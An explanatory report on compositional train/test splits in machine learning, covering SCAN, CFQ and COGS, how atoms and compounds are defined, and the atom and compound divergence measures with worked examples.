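# Train and test splits with familiar units and unseen combinations: how they are built and what they measure

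## What these splits are and what they are meant to show

A compositional split divides a dataset into training and test data so that the basic units of the test examples are familiar from training but their combinations are new, or at least differently distributed. Researchers call the units atoms and the combinations compounds. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Who directed Inception?", a compound whose atoms are the predicate "directed", the name "Inception" and the question pattern "Who [predicate] [entity]". The split is meant to measure compositional generalisation, which is correct performance on new combinations of familiar atoms.

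Machine learning relies on separate training and test data. The training data pair inputs with correct outputs, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces those outputs. The researcher then runs the model on the test inputs and counts the correct outputs. Since the test examples did not occur in training, a good score means that the model has done more than memorise the training data. Researchers usually make a random split, shuffling the whole collection and dividing it, for instance into four fifths for training and one fifth for testing. This gives the training and test data the same distribution. According to the survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), researchers on language processing relied on random splits for decades, until several studies found that models with near-perfect scores on them could fail drastically when a test required another form of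 generalisation.

### SCAN, and the trouble with random splits

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small artificial dataset that makes the problem easy to see. It pairs each of 20,910 commands in simplified English with the one sequence of actions that carries it out. The commands use 13 words, and the sequences use 6 actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN is a turn to the left. A grammar generates the commands, and a set of meaning rules determines their actions. For any x, "x twice" means performing the actions for x two times, and "x after y" means performing the actions for y and then those for x.

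Translating a sentence into a formal expression in this way is called semantic parsing. Practical versions turn a question into a database query. The usual score is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference, so an output that leaves out one of twenty actions scores zero.

SCAN is small enough that we can count what a random split holds back. The grammar yields 102 commands that contain neither "and" nor "after". Every other command joins two of those 102 with one of the two conjunctions, which gives 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808 more. Lake and Baroni put a random 80% of all commands into training. The test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new as a whole, but the training data included "jump opposite right after turn opposite right", which begins the same way, and "jump right twice after walk around right thrice", which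 ends the same way. Each of the two shared parts occurred 83 times in training. Even when they cut training to 2% of the commands, every short command in the test set, alone or as half of a longer one, still occurred in training, eight times on average. A model could therefore pass by memorising the 102 short commands whole and learning to join two answers in the right order, without learning what "twice" or "around" contributes.

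*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) showed that a system can score well on a conventional split without recombining parts of the queries it was trained on. The task was to translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues wrote a deliberately limited baseline that picks a query form from the training data and fills its slots with words from the question. One of their datasets, Advising, has 4,570 questions about university courses but only 211 distinct query forms, meaning queries with the names blanked out. On the conventional split, which only keeps the same question from appearing in both training and test data, the baseline answered 80% of the test questions correctly, more than any of the five other systems in the comparison. On a smaller dataset about restaurants,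 it reached 95%. They then split the data again so that no query form appeared in both training and test data. The baseline scored zero on both datasets because it cannot produce a query form that is missing from its training data.

So a score of 80% or 95% on a conventional split doesn't show whether a system has fully mastered the rules or cannot recombine familiar units at all. It can show other things, such as whether the system copes with the many ways people phrase the same request.

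### The jump split

The remedy is to choose the held-out examples by their structure. In SCAN's jump split, the training data contain every command without the word "jump", plus "jump" by itself, and the test data are all the longer commands that contain "jump". By the same count as before, that leaves 13,203 commands and the bare "jump" for training, and 7,706 commands for the test. A network trained on commands such as "run twice" and "walk and look" must then produce the actions for "jump twice" and "walk and jump". Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so that unfamiliarity with the word was unlikely to explain any failures. They based the split on a thought experiment in which a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". The recurrent networks they tested, which read a command word by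 word, had been almost perfect on the random split but got almost every jump command wrong.

*CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (Dessì and Baroni, 2019) uses SCAN's around-right split. Its training commands include many with "around" ("jump around left") and many with "right" ("turn opposite right"), but none with the phrase "around right". The test commands all contain that phrase, as in "walk around right".

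### Where the idea comes from

These tests are based on compositionality, the principle in the philosophy of language that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they are put together. The principle is usually named after Gottlob Frege, although he never stated it outright. Rudolf Carnap formulated it explicitly in 1947.

The principle is about languages, and in 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related claim about the minds that use them in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a person can learn one phrase without knowing another. They inferred that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can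 change places, and that the mind therefore cannot have the architecture of a connectionist network, the neural network of their day.

The argument did not establish what networks would do in practice. Researchers ran small experiments over the following thirty years, with mixed results. Lake and Baroni then tested the sequence-to-sequence networks that dominated machine translation at the time, and they framed SCAN explicitly as a test of Fodor's claim. They were looking for something narrower than the ability to handle new sentences. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, explains that a systematic rule applies in the same way to every item of the right type, but that a system can also handle an endless supply of new expressions through their loose similarity to old ones. Such similarity is enough to succeed on a random split,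 whereas the jump split was supposed to require a systematic rule.

### Three readings of "no combination is seen"

The common summary of these experiments, that the model has seen the parts but not the combinations, covers three rather different designs.

Taken literally, "familiar units and unseen combinations" means that training contains no combinations at all. The model learns each skill separately and is tested on tasks that require several together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses this design with language models, retraining each skill independently and without any examples of composed skills. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) applies it to robots. Control policies learn single manipulation skills and are then tested on held-out tasks that require more than one, which they seldom complete even when they do well on the single skills. Such a failure is hard to interpret, because nothing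 in the task-specific training shows the model how to combine skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that knowing the individual units is necessary but insufficient, and that models have to see units in combination before they learn to recombine them. A model that fails without having seen any combinations might therefore handle new ones after training on some.

A weaker requirement is that training contains combinations, only none of those in the test. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, state it formally. Let every input x consist of K components c₁, …, c_K, each with a fixed set of possible values, and let the correct output be

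f(x) = g(φ₁(c₁), …, φ_K(c_K)),

where each φ translates one component and g puts the translations together. The researcher divides the possible inputs into two sets with no member in common, in such a way that every value of every component occurs somewhere in the training set. The training data thus show every atom at work, and they show g at work, but on other combinations. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, define the matter in the same way for chains of functions, with no chain common to training and test. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) adds a boundary: if some test examples share no attribute value with the training data, the test is one of extrapolation and no longer of composition.

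The jump split fits this pattern, although, unusually, one atom occurs in no training combination. SCAN's random split also fits it if a "combination" is a whole command, because no test command occurs in training. The requirement is therefore meaningful only once the researcher specifies which combinations must be absent from training.

Keysers and colleagues compared whole distributions instead. They split the data so that every atom in the test set also occurs in the training set, with atom frequencies as similar as possible and compound frequencies as different as possible. For example, one could train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and test on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?", where the atoms are the same in both sets but the compounds differ. In a large dataset, some compounds may still appear in both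 sets, because the method looks at the overall distance between the distributions. Two numbers from 0 to 1, atom divergence and compound divergence, measure that distance. Van Zee (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, explains the motive. Researchers were already splitting data by length, sentence pattern and held-out word, but nobody could say which was the better test.

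Most work either holds out particular combinations or pushes the training and test distributions apart, and this report calls both designs "compositional splits". Both are still used for large language models. Xu and colleagues explain that retraining such a model is expensive, so researchers usually give it a prompt with a few training examples that together cover the atoms of the test item, and ask for the answer to the new combination.

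### From a score to an ability

A test set alone cannot establish compositional generalisation. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) distinguishes compositional generalisation from compositional behaviour, which an ordinary benchmark can measure; a claim about generalisation also requires information about the distribution the model generalises from. Even with that information, inferring from a score of 90% or 5% whether a model can recombine what it knows depends on five premises.

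1. The model knows the atoms. If it does not, it will fail on "jump twice" for reasons that have nothing to do with recombination, and the mere presence of an atom in the training data does not guarantee that the model has learned it. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore applies an "atomic gate": a question that chains several facts counts only if the model reliably knows each fact separately. Three base models, which had not yet been through training on human feedback, knew so few facts reliably that fewer than five questions were left at any chain length. Without the gate, their ignorance would have looked like an inability to compose.

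2. The test compounds are new to the model. This matters most when the score is high. It was a safe assumption while networks learned from the training half of the dataset and nothing else. A language model has already read a vast amount of other text, and it may have met the test compounds there, a problem that Xu and colleagues call combination leakage. Pruthi and colleagues point to a subtler failure, in which the compound is new on paper but its effect is old. If the commonest letter in a string is a vowel, then deleting the consonants and picking the commonest letter gives the same result in either order, so a model that has learned one order already has the answer to the other.

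3. The training data determine how the atoms combine. Lake and Baroni held that SCAN's do, since they illustrate "twice", "after" and the rest with many other verbs. Baroni later granted that a learner who meets "jump" only in isolation could reasonably conclude that it is a different sort of word and decline to extend the pattern. The difficulty is general: *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that compositional and non-compositional solutions may both fit the training data, in which case the training error cannot tell them apart. A model that settles on the non-compositional one has made a different guess from the researcher's, and the data did not rule it out.

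4. Nothing else that matters differs between training and test. Keysers and colleagues keep the atom frequencies close for this reason. Length is harder to control. In the splits they built for maximum compound divergence, the training examples were on average shorter than the test examples, and networks are known to struggle with long outputs whatever the outputs contain. They did check, and found that the difference in length explained far less of the variation in accuracy than compound divergence did.

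5. The result is not peculiar to one split, one dataset or one training run. When Lake and Baroni repeated their jump experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, the best network got about nine in ten of the new commands right, apparently because the action LTURN also occurs in the outputs for commands like "walk left". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reversed SCAN, so that the model had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models good at the original were not necessarily good at the reversed version. Chance in training can matter as much: in *Complexity Induction* (2026), accuracy on held-out combinations of colour and shape ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.9 across runs, depending on the random values with which the network started. Pruthi and colleagues blame the field's inconsistent findings on the habit of testing with a few splits drawn up ad hoc.

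## What counts as a unit and what counts as a combination

Whether a test example is a new combination depends on how the researcher divides examples into parts. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a current definition that makes this plain. It starts from a set P of primitives, which are the atoms, and a set R of composition rules. The type of an example is a pair (p, r), where p is the set of primitives in the example and r is the rule that combines them. A split qualifies if no type occurs in both training and test data:

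C_train ∩ C_test = ∅.

We have to choose P and R before we can apply this definition, and its exact form matters too. Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentences "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" use the same primitives and the same rule, so the definition, read literally, puts them in one type, and the second would not be new to a model trained on the first. Yet going from one sentence to the other was Fodor and Pylyshyn's prime example of recombination. To count it as recombination, we have to make each word's position part of the compound.

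### Rules as atoms: CFQ

Keysers and colleagues built the dataset CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) so that they had a record of how each example was put together. It has 239,357 English questions about films and the people and companies connected with them. Each question is paired with a query, written in the SPARQL query language, that retrieves the answer from the public database Freebase. A program generated the questions and queries by applying rules, and these rules are the atoms. CFQ has 443 of them, compared with 38 for SCAN when Keysers and colleagues rebuilt it in the same way.

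The rules fall into four kinds. The 211 grammar rules produce English text and its meaning in an intermediate logical notation. The 17 inference rules rewrite expressions in that notation, and the 21 resolution rules turn the result into SPARQL. The remaining 194 are knowledge rules, which supply facts such as Freebase's name for the relation between a director and a film.

The question "Who directed [entity]?", where [entity] stands for a film, shows how the rules work together. One grammar rule forms a question from a question phrase and a verb phrase. Others supply "who", meaning "person", and "directed", meaning "an act of directing a film". Two more give the verb phrase an object and put the placeholder in that position. The resulting logical expression describes a person who is the subject of an act of directing whose object is the entity. Inference rules remove the act and leave a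 direct relation between the director and the film. Finally, resolution rules convert this into a query for everything that is a person and directed the entity. Keysers and colleagues list 36 rules for this three-word question: ten grammar rules, five inference rules, twelve resolution rules and nine knowledge rules.

The program records each application of a rule as a node in a graph. It draws an arrow from one node to another when it can apply the second rule only after the first. The compounds are parts of these graphs, called subgraphs. The program normalises the graphs so that a combination of rules looks the same in every question that contains it.

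A compound in this sense can be a pattern that has no name in grammar. One test question in CFQ is "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training data had 1,432 questions of the form "Did … [verb] and [verb] …?" with one object, and 909 with one verb and two objects joined by "and", but none with both conjunctions. All three kinds of network that Keysers and colleagues trained got this question wrong in every run.

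Keysers and colleagues also required every rule to behave the same way wherever it applies, which excludes rules with an "if … then … else" in them. Suppose the rule for "directed" produced one database relation after "who" and a different one elsewhere. A model could see the rule a thousand times after "who" and still have no way to know what it does elsewhere. The atom would not really be familiar, and an error would reflect a gap in the training data. They also kept the number of rules small, so that the variety of the questions comes from combining rules and each rule is common enough to balance between training and test. If a researcher instead wrote one rule per question, every question would be an atom and there would be no compounds to test.

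### A word in a role: COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, took their decomposition from linguistics. The task is to translate an English sentence into a logical form. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event of smiling whose agent is x₁. In many of the tests the compound is a word in a grammatical role. The word "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and in the test as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog").

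To test whether a model can use a familiar word in a new role, the training data must contain the word in one role and never in the other. Kim and Linzen therefore add one exposure example for each test that depends on a particular word. The 24,155 training examples include 15 of these. Some are a single word with its meaning, such as "shark", similar to the bare "jump" in SCAN. Kim and Linzen justify the small number with evidence from people, citing a study in which children just under three could use an invented verb in the passive after hearing eight different uses of it in active sentences.

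A single sentence may not be enough to make a word familiar to a network, though. When Kim and Linzen gave 100 exposure examples instead of one, their Transformer's average accuracy rose from 35% to 63%. The extra sentences used "hedgehog" only as a subject, so they made the atom more familiar without revealing the compound.

COGS has 21 tests with 1,000 sentences each. In *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022) classify 18 as lexical and 3 as structural. In a lexical test, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but the two did not occur together in training. Examples are the hedgehog test and a test in which verbs seen only in the active during training appear in the passive.

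In a structural test, the structure itself is new. One of the three structural tests uses phrases such as "on the plate", which describe only grammatical objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but describe subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two use deeper nesting. Training sentences nest "that" clauses or prepositional phrases at most two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and test sentences nest them three to twelve deep. Only the number of repetitions is new. Training already shows one "that" clause inside another, so the deeper sentences would contain no new compounds if we defined compounds as pairs of neighbouring rules.

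The compounds that COGS tests never occur in training, whereas a CFQ split may leave some compounds on both sides. Kim and Linzen, who built COGS, object that a CFQ split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. Unlike CFQ, however, COGS is not designed to match the frequencies of atoms in training and test. For example, "hedgehog" is the subject of one training sentence and the object of a thousand test sentences. A low score on that test could therefore be due to the word's rarity as well as its new role.

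What COGS counts as familiar can also surprise. Kim (2022), in *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates the design with three training sentences: "A hedgehog ate the cake", "Alex danced" and "The butterfly saw a flower". The test sentence "Alex saw a hedgehog" is a new combination, because "hedgehog" has not been an object. "Alex saw the cake" is not, because every word keeps a role it has already had, although nobody in the training data saw a cake. Other definitions of a compound give other verdicts on the same two sentences:

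| Compound | "Alex saw the cake" | "Alex saw a hedgehog" |
|---|---|---|
| A word in a grammatical role (COGS) | seen | new |
| A verb with its object | new | new |
| A sentence pattern with the noun phrases blanked out | seen | seen |

The second row describes a realistic case. *Reachability Is Not Generalization* (2026) uses verb-noun pairs as compounds for actions in video, and finds that this decomposition lets a model name an unseen pair but does not ensure that the model recognises one.

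### Attributes and operations

In image data, the units are usually attribute values such as a colour or a shape. A model might train on red cubes and blue spheres and be tested on blue cubes. This is the simplest case and best fits the formula of Xu and colleagues, because every object has exactly one value for each attribute. The values have no order and do not nest inside each other, so these combinations have no equivalent of the difference between "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John".

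Other visual tests use operations as atoms. In *COGITAO* (2025), a model transforms objects on a grid, and the compounds are sequences of transformations. In one test, the model trains on single transformations and some pairs, then is tested on unseen pairs. Another test omits the single transformations from training, and a third uses sequences of three transformations. *COGITAO* also has tests in which the grid grows or the number of objects rises from one or two to three or four, but it classes these as "environmental" generalisation because its atoms are transformations. If the objects were the atoms, a scene with four of them would be a new combination.

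A similar design works for language models. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) defines five operations on strings of Greek letters and asks a model to carry out a chain of them. One of its training sets contains three-step and five-step chains, but the five-step chains use at most two different operations. For a model trained on this set, a five-step chain with three different operations is a new combination, even though its length and all its operations are familiar.

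### Is "turn left" one atom or two?

Researchers decompose even a dataset as small as SCAN in different ways. Lake and Baroni treat "turn left" as one primitive command with the action LTURN, just like "jump". *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) describes the grammar the same way. *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality* (2022), however, lists "turn" with the action words and "left" with the direction words, so "turn left" consists of two atoms.

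*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes a system that searches for a grammar that fits the examples, and it also arrived at two atoms. In its grammar, "left" produces LTURN and "turn" produces nothing. "Walk left" is LTURN WALK, so "turn left" is LTURN followed by nothing. This is odd as an account of English, but it also covers "turn opposite left" and "turn around left", for which Lake and Baroni need separate rules. Both analyses assign the same actions to every command, so the data fit both equally well.

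The choice of units affects what one of the founding experiments tested. Lake and Baroni's networks did far better when "turn left" was the command shown only in isolation during training than when "jump" was. If "turn left" is one atom, the two splits pose the same problem with different words. If it is two, the "turn left" split is much easier, because its training data include commands such as "turn right twice" and "walk left twice", which show both atoms in many combinations. Lake and Baroni attributed the better result to LTURN appearing in other training outputs. On the two-atom analysis, this amounts to saying that the networks had already learned "left" well.

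The around-right split raises the same problem with larger units. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) describes SCAN as built from 12 templates, one of which is "[Primitive] around right", with a slot for a word such as "walk". Holding out every command with "around right" produces a compositional split only if the atoms are "around" and "right". If the atoms are the templates, it removes one of them from training. Templates are a reasonable choice of unit, since *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) derives partly filled templates from the training data and uses them to improve accuracy on this split and the jump split.

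### Words in pieces

A word is an atom in COGS, but it can also be a compound. *Subword Segmental Machine Translation* (2023) applies the method of Keysers and colleagues to translation from English into Zulu, a language that packs many morphemes into one word. Morphemes are the smallest meaningful parts of words, like "un", "break" and "able" in "unbreakable". Here they are the atoms, and whole words are the compounds. The experiment used two test sets of 300 sentences, with compound divergences from the training data of 0.2 and 0.3 and about the same atom divergence. Four translation systems averaged 54.1 on the first and 51.5 on the second, on a scale that measures overlap in character sequences. Because the drop and the test sets are both small, this is weak evidence that new words made of known morphemes are hard to translate.

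The study also compared morphemes with the pieces of text that the systems process. A language model does not normally receive whole words. A tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces, and the standard methods choose these largely by how often strings of letters occur. In Zulu, only about half of the cuts made by byte-pair encoding, a very common method, fell on a boundary between morphemes, and the method found only 30% of those boundaries. A morpheme that counts as a familiar atom may therefore have reached the network only inside various larger pieces. Conversely, if a tokeniser cuts the English word "hedgehog" into "hedge" and "hog", the network has to combine two pieces to form a word that COGS treats as a unit.

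### Idioms and context

All the decompositions so far assume that an atom contributes the same thing wherever it occurs. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, call this local compositionality and compare it to arithmetic, where (3 + 5) is 8 in any formula. Under global compositionality, the meaning of a part may depend on the rest of the sentence. Some English sentences require this, such as "She hated bananas and she liked dates", where a translator needs the first half to know that the dates are fruit. CFQ largely avoids such cases by design, since each name refers to one entity and the questions have one reading. Dankers and colleagues argue that tests on data of this kind cannot show how models handle the compositionality of ordinary language.

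Dankers and colleagues trained networks to translate English into Dutch, using up to 69 million pairs of sentences. Since a sentence has many correct translations, they measured consistency instead of accuracy. In one test they joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same. A strictly local system would always pass, but the networks often changed their translation of the second sentence. The researchers examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the tests of recombination, 40% of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the two translations, 38% were equally good rephrasings, and 16% reflected ambiguities in the English. Counting every departure from local composition as a failure would therefore have overstated the number of mistakes.

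The networks could also be too local with idioms, translating them word by word. The Dutch for "by heart" is "uit het hoofd", literally "from the head", so a translation containing "hart" ("heart") is wrong. Dankers and colleagues followed 20 idioms through training and found that the networks went through a phase of translating them literally before learning the idiomatic version. In that phase, the networks applied the general rule to new cases, which is what a compositional split is supposed to reward.

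Kim shows that the way an idiom is treated affects how a split is scored. Suppose the training data contain "The victim kicked the bucket", meaning that the victim died, and the test sentence is "The suspect kicked the bucket". If a verb always combines with its object in the same way, the compositional answer is that the suspect struck a bucket. If the theory of English has a special clause for "kicked" followed by "the bucket", the answer is that the suspect died. CFQ's rules may not contain this kind of condition. A third option is to treat "kicked the bucket" as a single atom, in which case the test only combines a familiar atom with a new subject.

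Kim concludes that what counts as compositional generalisation depends on the theory of the language that the researcher assumes. The best argument for artificial data is that they make this theory explicit. The designer of a dataset such as COGS has to write down the syntax, the meanings and the rules that connect them, so anyone can inspect the theory. A critic who thinks the decomposition is wrong can point to the rule in question and build another split. A researcher who uses a natural corpus also has to assume some units, but has no generating rules to check them against.

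Explicit rules allow a direct comparison of decompositions. Keysers and colleagues split CFQ by query pattern, much as Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had split their data. If the compound is the whole pattern, every test query is a new combination. But when Keysers and colleagues measured the same split with subgraphs of rule applications as the compounds, the compound divergence was only 0.008, almost the same as the 0.000 of a random split. The splits they designed to maximise the divergence scored about 0.7.

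The written rules are not the only possible ones, as "turn left" shows, and a network is trained only on the examples. A low score on COGS therefore shows that a model does not extend the training data as Kim and Linzen's grammar does. It also shows a failure to recombine familiar units only if the units in their grammar are the right ones.

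## Measuring how far units and combinations differ between training and test

After defining atoms and compounds, researchers can count both in the training and test data and calculate how far the counts differ. Keysers and colleagues call their method distribution-based compositionality assessment. Their splits follow its two principles. Atom frequencies should be similar in training and test, with every test atom present in training, and compound frequencies should differ.

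The test is hard because its compounds differ from those in training. Keeping the atoms similar removes other sources of difficulty. If a model trained mainly on questions about directors and was tested mainly on questions about costume designers, it might fail because it had little practice with the vocabulary, and its score would be poor evidence of how well it recombines familiar units.

### The formulas

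The calculation starts by turning counts into shares. Let p_k be the share of atom k among all atom occurrences in the training set, and q_k its share in the test set. Keysers and colleagues measure the overlap between the two lists of shares, P and Q, with the Chernoff coefficient, a standard tool of statistics:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α).

The sum runs over all atoms, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher fixes in advance. If the shares are identical in both sets, each term equals p_k and the sum is 1. If no atom occurs in both sets, every term contains a zero and the sum is 0. The same formula works for compounds, with their shares in place of the atoms' shares. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient:

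atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5, calculated from the atoms;

compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1, calculated from the compounds.

With α = 0.5, each term is the square root of p_k · q_k. The training and test shares have equal influence, so swapping the two sets doesn't change the result. This suits atoms because the aim is to make their training and test distributions match.

Keysers and colleagues recommend an atom divergence of at most 0.02. If a dataset has two atoms that occur equally often in training but in a ratio of 70 to 30 in the test, the atom divergence is 0.021, just over the limit. A split could still meet the limit if an atom that never occurs in training made up almost 4% of the test occurrences, so the separate requirement that every test atom occur in training is necessary. SCAN's jump split meets that requirement but has an atom divergence of 0.08, because "jump" is much more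 common in the test than in training.

For compounds, Keysers and colleagues chose α = 0.1 because they considered it more important whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its frequency there matches the test. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (2022) gives the same reason when it applies the measure to database queries. The small exponent has this effect because it shrinks the differences between nonzero training shares but leaves a share of zero at zero. A share of 1% raised to the power 0.1 is 0.63, and a share of 0.01% is 0.40. The test share is raised to the power 0.9, which changes it much less.

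### Examples with two compounds

Suppose a dataset contains only two compounds, "walk twice" and "jump twice". The table gives their shares in that order, along with the divergence for both values of α.

| Training shares | Test shares | Divergence with α = 0.1 | Divergence with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.29 |
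| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.15 | 0.40 |

In the first row, "jump twice" is missing from training but makes up half of the test. Only "walk twice" contributes to the sum, with 1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.54, so the compound divergence is 0.46. In the second row, "jump twice" makes up 1% of the training occurrences. It contributes 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.34, which raises the sum to 0.87 and lowers the divergence from 0.46 to 0.13. With α = 0.5, the same change lowers the divergence only from 0.29 to 0.23.

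The third row swaps the training and test shares of the first. Every compound in the test now occurs in training, and the divergence is only 0.07, even though half of the training data contains a compound that is absent from the test. With α = 0.5, swapping the shares does not change the divergence.

In the last row, both compounds appear in both sets, but in opposite proportions. The row's divergence is the largest in the table with α = 0.5, and about a third of the first row's with α = 0.1, where it is lower because neither compound is new.

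This sensitivity to mere presence means the divergence can drop sharply even when the test stays almost as hard. If "jump twice" accounted for one training occurrence in 100,000, the divergence in the first row would still fall by more than a third, from 0.46 to 0.29, although a network may learn next to nothing from a single occurrence.

### Compounds inside larger compounds

In CFQ, compounds are parts of the graph that records how the rules produced a question, and they overlap because a small part usually lies inside several larger ones. Suppose "edit and direct" occurred only in questions beginning with "Did", and a split put all of those questions in the test set. A plain count would include this one difference several times, once for "edit and direct", once for the whole pattern "Did … edit and direct …?", and once for every part in between.

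Keysers and colleagues reduce such double counting by giving each compound G a weight in each example that contains it:

w(G) = max_g [1 − max_G′ P(G′ | G)].

Here g runs over the occurrences of G in the example, and G′ runs over the larger compounds that contain g. P(G′ | G) is the proportion of G's occurrences in the whole dataset that lie inside G′.

To calculate the weight, we take an occurrence of G and find the larger compound around it that most often surrounds G in the dataset. If that compound surrounds G 60% of the time, the weight is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If G occurs only inside one larger compound, the weight is 0, and only the larger compound counts. If G occurs in many contexts, none of them common, the weight is close to 1. When an example contains G more than once, we use the occurrence with the highest weight.

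The weights determine how much each compound contributes to p_k and q_k, and help determine which compounds are included in the calculation. A graph of rule applications has too many parts to count them all, so Keysers and colleagues generate a large selection, add up each compound's weights over the dataset, and keep the compounds with the highest totals.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023), in *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation*, adapted this method to Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament speeches. Their atoms are lemmas (the dictionary forms of words) and the grammatical relations between them. A compound is two lemmas joined by a relation, such as "workable" modifying "solution". If "workable" occurred as a modifier ten times, eight of them with "solution", then the smaller unit, "workable"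 modifying any word, would get a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Moisio and colleagues discard everything with a weight below 0.5, so they would exclude this unit.

The weights depend on the whole dataset. If someone added a thousand questions in which "edit and direct" appeared in new surroundings, its weight would rise in the old questions too. The compound divergence of a split therefore depends partly on which other examples the dataset contains.

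### Why 0.7 does not mean 70% unseen

If α were 0, the maximum of about 0.7 that Keysers and colleagues reached on CFQ would mean that about 70% of the test compounds were absent from training. Any positive share raised to the power 0 is 1, so the sum would add up the test shares of the compounds that also occur in training, and subtracting it from 1 would leave the unseen share.

With α = 0.1, the divergence also depends on how often compounds occur in training, and quite different splits can have the same divergence. In each row of the next table, the training and test sets share exactly one compound.

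| Unseen share of the test | Shared compound's share of the test | Shared compound's share of training | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 26% | 100% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.3% | 0.70 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.0006% | 0.70 |

The first row shows the highest possible unseen share at a divergence of 0.70. In the last row, the test's only compound also occurs in training, but extremely rarely. Actual splits contain thousands of compounds and mix these cases. Keysers and colleagues plotted a small selection of compounds from a CFQ split with a divergence of 0.694. Most occurred in only one set, but some occurred in both, often with very different frequencies.

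A test set can contain many familiar combinations even when its divergence from the training set is 1.0. Moisio and colleagues reached that value on Europarl, which means that none of the compounds they counted occurred in both sets. But to keep the calculation manageable, they had excluded the 200 most frequent lemmas and all lemmas with fewer than ten occurrences. Combinations involving the excluded words could occur in both sets without affecting the divergence, so only some of the word pairs in the test sentences were new.

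A split's atom and compound divergence do not show which compounds are new in the test. Many different splits of a dataset can have the same two values, and a given compound may appear only in training in one split, only in the test in another, and on both sides in a third. Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues (2021) criticise CFQ's splits for this reason in *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing*. CFQ's splits optimise what they call a "gross metric" over all compounds, so a researcher who sees a wrong answer cannot easily tell which new construction caused it. COGS, by contrast, has a separate test for each kind of novelty.

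### Comparing different datasets

The same divergence formula can give numbers with different meanings, depending on what is counted. For CFQ, the compounds come from rules that cover both the English question and the database query. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) takes them from the output alone. In FunQL, one of the query languages it uses, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. The paper requires only that each atom occur at least once in training. A split with high compound divergence may therefore also have large differences in atom frequency between training and test, which CFQ rules out by limiting atom divergence to 0.02.

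*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies the measure to videos and keeps the limit of 0.02 on atom divergence. The atoms are the 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes used to label what happens in the videos, and a split qualifies if its compound divergence exceeds 0.6. This value describes combinations of labels, whereas the 0.7 of a CFQ split describes combinations of grammar rules, so we cannot conclude that the video split demands less recombination. *Distribution-based compositionality assessment of natural language corpora*, the public code for applying the method to ordinary text, requires users to define the atoms and compounds themselves.

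Compound divergence also depends on how varied the data is. Random splits of CFQ have a compound divergence of zero, but Moisio and colleagues measured between 0.52 and 0.60 for random splits of Europarl. Ordinary language contains many rare combinations, and one that occurs only once in the whole collection cannot appear in both training and test, so it cannot contribute to the overlap.

The size of the test set changes the result for a similar reason. With 200,000 training sentences each time, compound divergence was 0.60 for a random test set of 3,000 sentences, 0.55 for one of 10,000, and 0.52 for one of 30,000. Atom divergence also fell, from 0.28 to 0.13, but this was still far above the limit of 0.02.

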